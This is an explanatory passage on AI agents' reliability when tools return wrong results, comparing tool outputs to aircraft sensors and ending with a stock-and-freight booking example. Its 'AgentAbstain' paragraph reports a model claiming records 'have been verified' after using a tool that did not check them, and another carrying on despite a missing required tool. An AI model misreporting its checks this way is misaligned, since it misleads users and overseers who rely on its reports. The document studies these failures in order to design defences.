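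GPT-4o mini completed 20 tasks with the neutral message but not with the advice, and all 20 involved request limits lasting one or five seconds. With the advice, the agents stopped and reported that they could not finish. As on Air France 447, detecting the fault did not ensure the right response. The advice had told the agents to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. That instruction may have encouraged them to give up, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

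A later version also listed the operations that had taken place. On six other tasks, the agent reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs with this version, compared with 142 with the neutral message. This information helps when a confirmation is lost, because the agent can continue from the issue it has already created.

### How the choice of faults affects the results

The experimenters' choice of faults can determine which defence does best. Half of ToolMaze's silent faults disappear after one call, which favours retries, while the catalogue's faults were permanent, which favours withholding. Counting questions also suit an exact check. Dip and colleagues found that 61 of 84 operations offered by 13 public services allowed some exact check, but most requests to look up a single record did not.

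The percentages also describe particular models. Kraishan tested three model families and capped each trial at 15 tool calls, which ended 27% of the trials. The GPT-5.6 models in the catalogue experiment all came from one company and ran on a private platform whose logs the researchers could not release.

Apart from Sun and colleagues' conference paper, these experiments come from recent preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Several teams using different tasks found that agents handle explicit errors better than plausible wrong values, so that finding is fairly secure. The evidence that withholding a wrong result works much better than warning the agent about it comes from one team, although that team recorded its predictions in advance and reported the 13 out of 39 that failed.

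Developers can test their own agents instead of relying on these averages. Mazumder and Lia's program records a normal run with the developer's tools, then repeats it with one tool result changed. After the developer adds a fix, the program introduces the same fault again. A pass shows only that the fix worked for that fault in that task.

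## Where the comparison between sensors and tool outputs breaks down

Researchers who test agents by falsifying a tool's result are using a method engineers developed for conventional machines. The method works well on agents, but tools differ from sensors in five ways that affect which defences help. Few researchers have compared the two directly, so the unattributed arguments in this section are inferences from evidence gathered for other purposes.

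### A tool answers whatever the agent asks

A thermometer measures the temperature in one place without the controller having to specify a request, but an agent decides what to request each time it uses a tool. The tool can therefore work perfectly and still return a misleading result because the request was wrong.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) gives an example from a simulated factory. A user asked an agent about defects at the bonding station. The station's identifier was S4, but the agent made up a plausible one, BOND-1. The database had no records for BOND-1, so it returned an empty result, and the agent reported that the station had no defects. In fact, the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. A second database would not have helped, because it would have had no records for BOND-1 either.

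Chethan, who works at Siemens, measured how often one model, Qwen3-32B, made up identifiers in 72 tool calls. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

The catalogue of 36 agent problems by Zhou and colleagues also suggests that many errors start before the tool call. Eight concern the agent's goals, context, reasoning or planning, while only three concern the tool itself. For example, a student might tell a music-tutoring agent "this is too slow", meaning either the playback or the pace of the lessons. If the agent changes the wrong one, no check on the tool will reveal the mistake.

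Sensors can also measure the wrong thing, as the thermometer above the radiator did. But an engineer chooses a thermometer's position once and can correct it once, whereas an agent makes a new choice with every call. A developer can narrow that choice. When Chethan restricted the tools to a list of real identifiers, the made-up ones disappeared, which was almost guaranteed because the tools no longer accepted anything else. The agent could still have picked a real but wrong identifier, such as S3, the riveting station.

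### A text answer can change overnight

Monitors that flag sudden changes work because physical quantities take time to change, but most facts that an agent looks up can change instantly. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives the example of PayPal, which got a new chief executive on 1 March 2026. A check for sudden changes would have flagged the correct new name that day and accepted the old one.

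Text usually has no numerical range, though some wrong answers are easier to believe than others. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models a search tool and rewrote its results to contain false answers. For a question about Germany's chancellor, the false answer was a former chancellor, an invented name or the number 11.

| False answer in the search results | How often models adopted it |
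|---|---|
| Believable, such as a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Invented name or implausible number | 36.9% |
| Answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" | 12.6% |

Ordinary code can test some properties of text, such as whether the answer to a "who" question is a person or whether an airport code appears in the official list. The first test would reject "11" but not an outdated answer such as the former chancellor, which is the kind of error models are most likely to accept. Checking the date of the source would be more useful for catching that error.

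The models judged plausibility poorly even when the tool outputs were numbers. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave them arithmetic problems and a tool that ran code but returned wrong results. The models adopted 35.5% of results that were off by a factor of up to two, and 24.5% of those off by a factor of between two and about 100.

### A language model can reject a correct result

A controller treats a number the same way every time, but a language model's response can depend on how the number reaches it. Yang and colleagues gave six models wrong arithmetic results, and the models adopted 40.2% of those that came from the code tool but only 1.8% of those the user supplied. The two set-ups also differed in whether the models could call tools, so the apparent source may not explain the whole gap.

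A model can also ignore a correct tool result. *Magnet* (2025) mentions a model that sometimes gave a fixed date, such as 2 May 2024, whatever date its tool returned.

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines how models that solve maths problems by writing and running code sometimes ignore the code's correct results. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model kept the 18 it had worked out itself. In every combination of the four models and four problem sets tested, at least 15% of wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result.

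Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how confident the model was in the code it had written. They told it to accept the result if its confidence was high and to reconsider its reasoning otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. All eight were fairly small open models trained for this kind of task, so the figures may not apply to general-purpose agents.

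When a tool's output conflicts with a model's memory, trusting the tool is usually the better choice, but the tool can still be wrong. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had several older models answer questions once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of the questions. The tool-based answer was right in about half of those conflicts, the remembered answer was right in about a fifth, and neither was right in the rest. When the larger models had to choose between the two, they wrongly chose memory about 40% of the time and wrongly chose the tool about as often, though the paper defines these two measures inconsistently.

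Models sometimes appear to reject evidence that they never read. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. When they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether PayPal's former chief executive still held the job, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes. It cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website. In a controlled test with 50 outdated claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 when it had to find the right page among search results, and it opened no pages in those 14 cases. When the researchers put the right page in its prompt, it endorsed none.

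Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims when the page was in its prompt. Walters and colleagues also used questions about footballers who had changed clubs to estimate which answer this model favoured at each stage of its internal processing. When it answered wrongly, it favoured the new club for a while but the old one at the end. The prompts in this test also named the old club, so the model's training may not be the only cause of these errors.

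Models may also check some correct results more than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that models looking for security flaws in code checked a scanner's warnings more than its reassurances. A warning gives the location of a supposedly missing safeguard, so the model can look there. A reassurance gives the model less reason to look, so a false reassurance is more dangerous than a false warning.

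Telling a model to be more sceptical can make it adopt fewer false results but also make it less accurate when results are correct. In Yang and colleagues' search tests with six models, a prompt to compare results with prior knowledge reduced the adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%. It also reduced accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. If both kinds of error do equal harm, this prompt is worth using only when more than about 30% of results are false. A prompt to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy with correct results at 94.2%.

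Fixed rules can reject correct readings too, as the computers on Lufthansa 1829 did when they rejected the only working sensor. But an engineer can calculate from the rule when that will happen, while a developer can only run tests to estimate how often a model will reject a correct tool output.

### An agent can usually wait

An aircraft has to keep flying when its readings are in doubt, but an agent can often pause, query another source, ask the user or decline to answer. It keeps this advantage over a flight computer until it does something irreversible. An AI agent booking travel, for example, can keep checking a doubtful fare until it buys the ticket.

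The extra time helps only if the agent uses it well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which the agent should have declined to confirm some records because they were spatially implausible. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that did not check spatial plausibility, then reported that the timestamps "have been verified". In another case, a model told the user that a required word-counting tool was missing but carried on with the later steps.

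Abstaining can also be a mistake. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that models sometimes abandoned a correct answer they had from memory because a tool had returned nothing.

How long a system can safely wait depends more on its task than on whether it is an aircraft or an agent. The redesigned MCAS can switch off, while an agent that trades shares or controls a cooling system may do harm by waiting.

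### Agents and their tools keep changing

Aircraft engineers analyse a fixed design against a list of possible faults, and regulators must approve major changes. An AI agent can change several times a week because its developer edits the prompt, the supplier updates the model or a tool's operator renames a field.

Many agents also behave differently from run to run when nothing has changed. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 84.4% of the time for the most consistent model, but only 41.7% for three others.

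Frequent changes to an agent increase the amount of testing it needs. A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the prompt changes every week and the developer repeats the test each time, the agent needs about 156,000 test runs a year.

Certified systems change too, and some accidents happened because engineers did not analyse a change properly. Boeing raised MCAS's limit but kept the old severity grade, and Ariane 5 reused software from a rocket with a different trajectory. These cases strengthen the argument for retesting an agent after each change. Developers can also stay on one version of the model and keep the harness simple enough to analyse. But they cannot stop the web from changing, and suppliers eventually retire old models. Yang and colleagues warn that both kinds of change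 could prevent others from reproducing their results exactly.

### Are these only differences of degree?

A defender of the sensor comparison could point out that several of the accidents did not begin with broken hardware. Ariane 501 and probably Mars Polar Lander were lost because software misread signals from working hardware. Carmakers also have a separate standard for sensors that work but are inadequate for the situation. Engineers are therefore already familiar with misread signals and badly chosen measurements.

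Sensors and tool outputs may differ only in degree, but the difference is large enough to affect which methods work. Ariane's programmers could have checked each of their seven risky conversions against the new trajectory, but nobody can list every question an agent might type into a search engine.

Some tools are also much more like sensors than others. A tool that returns the stock of one product in one warehouse is fairly close to a sensor, while a web search is not.

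### Other precedents

Databases and distributed systems (computers that cooperate over a network) may be better precedents for tools that change something. An agent can reread a thermometer without changing the room's temperature, but if it sends a payment twice, it spends twice as much.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) applies lessons from these fields to agents. Its harness checks an action's status before any retry and gives each action a unique number, the same two protections described earlier for unconfirmed payments. A status check made too early can miss an action that succeeded, because a new record may take time to reach every copy of a database.

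In one simulated task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that checked first. Each agent was run only 25 times, always with the same model.

Databases also offer transactions, which make either all of a set of changes or none of them. But a transaction does not make the data true, so a database can reliably give every agent the same wrong stock figure.

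Human fact-checkers deal with claims that can't be checked against physical limits and with sources that have a motive to mislead. They ask who made a claim and how that person could know, then look for the original document. These questions suit an agent that compares products on the web, where a seller may profit from a false statement. Schlichtkrull argues for automated fact-checking as a defence for agents, even though current systems make errors. But careful fact-checking is too slow for thousands of routine stock queries.

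An agent can also be compared to the person monitoring an automated system, such as a pilot, rather than to the system itself, such as an autopilot. Kraishan and *Trusting the Tool* both liken agents to operators who accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*.

The sensor comparison does not explain why two Qwen models adopted wrong results from the code tool even though their written reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of those cases. A monitor raises an alarm every time a residual exceeds its threshold. The models, like some of the crews who lost their airspeed readings, detected the problem but did not respond correctly.

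### Booking freight from a wrong stock figure

Suppose a garden retailer wants at least 500 pumps in its Leeds warehouse. Its agent queries the stock service, which returns a count of 60. The agent prepares to book a lorry to bring 440 more from a supplier in Milan. The lorry costs £3,100, and the retailer can cancel the booking for free until 4 pm.

The warehouse actually holds 600 pumps. A software update that morning made the service count cartons of ten instead of single pumps, and the agent's request did not specify a unit. Each of the five differences weakens a check that might have caught the mistake.

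| Check | What happens | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the stock service again | It returns 60 again | The request still doesn't specify a unit |
| Reject figures below 0 or above 5,000 | 60 passes | The wrong figure is believable |
| Ask the model whether 60 looks right | It may say yes or no | Its judgement is unpredictable |
| Ask the warehouse staff | They can correct the figure | Their answer may arrive after 4 pm |
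| Rely on last month's tests | The tests had passed | The service has changed since then |

Comparing today's stock with yesterday's would help only if the harness had saved yesterday's figure. Yesterday's 610 pumps minus the 10 sold since leaves 600, which doesn't match the 60 the updated service reports. But if the harness gets all the figures from the updated service, they are 61 cartons yesterday, 1 sold and 60 left. These add up, so the check passes.

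Checking the stock figure against the company's accounts works despite all five differences. Before every booking, the harness subtracts the pumps sold from the pumps bought. If the company has bought 2,000 and sold 1,400, it should have 600, so the harness holds the booking because the reported stock doesn't match. The developer wrote this query in advance, so a mistake in the agent's request doesn't affect it. The check doesn't need limits on what counts as a believable stock figure, and ordinary code makes the comparison instead of the model. Because it runs every time, just before the retailer commits any money, it can catch a change made that morning. It would fail if the same update had also switched the accounts from counting pumps to counting cartons.

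A spending limit also still works, because it does not depend on detecting the error. If the freight company requires a manager's approval for any booking above £1,000, the agent cannot book the £3,100 lorry on its own. The limit should cover the day's total, or the agent could book several smaller lorries. The manager also needs to see the accounts figure, because the agent's request will give a convincing reason for the booking.

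A unique booking number survives as well, though it prevents a different mistake, a second lorry after a lost confirmation.

The accounts can also be wrong when the stock service is right. If thieves had taken 540 pumps, the service would correctly report 60 while the accounts still showed 600. The harness would then block a delivery the retailer needed, until someone counted the pumps in the warehouse.
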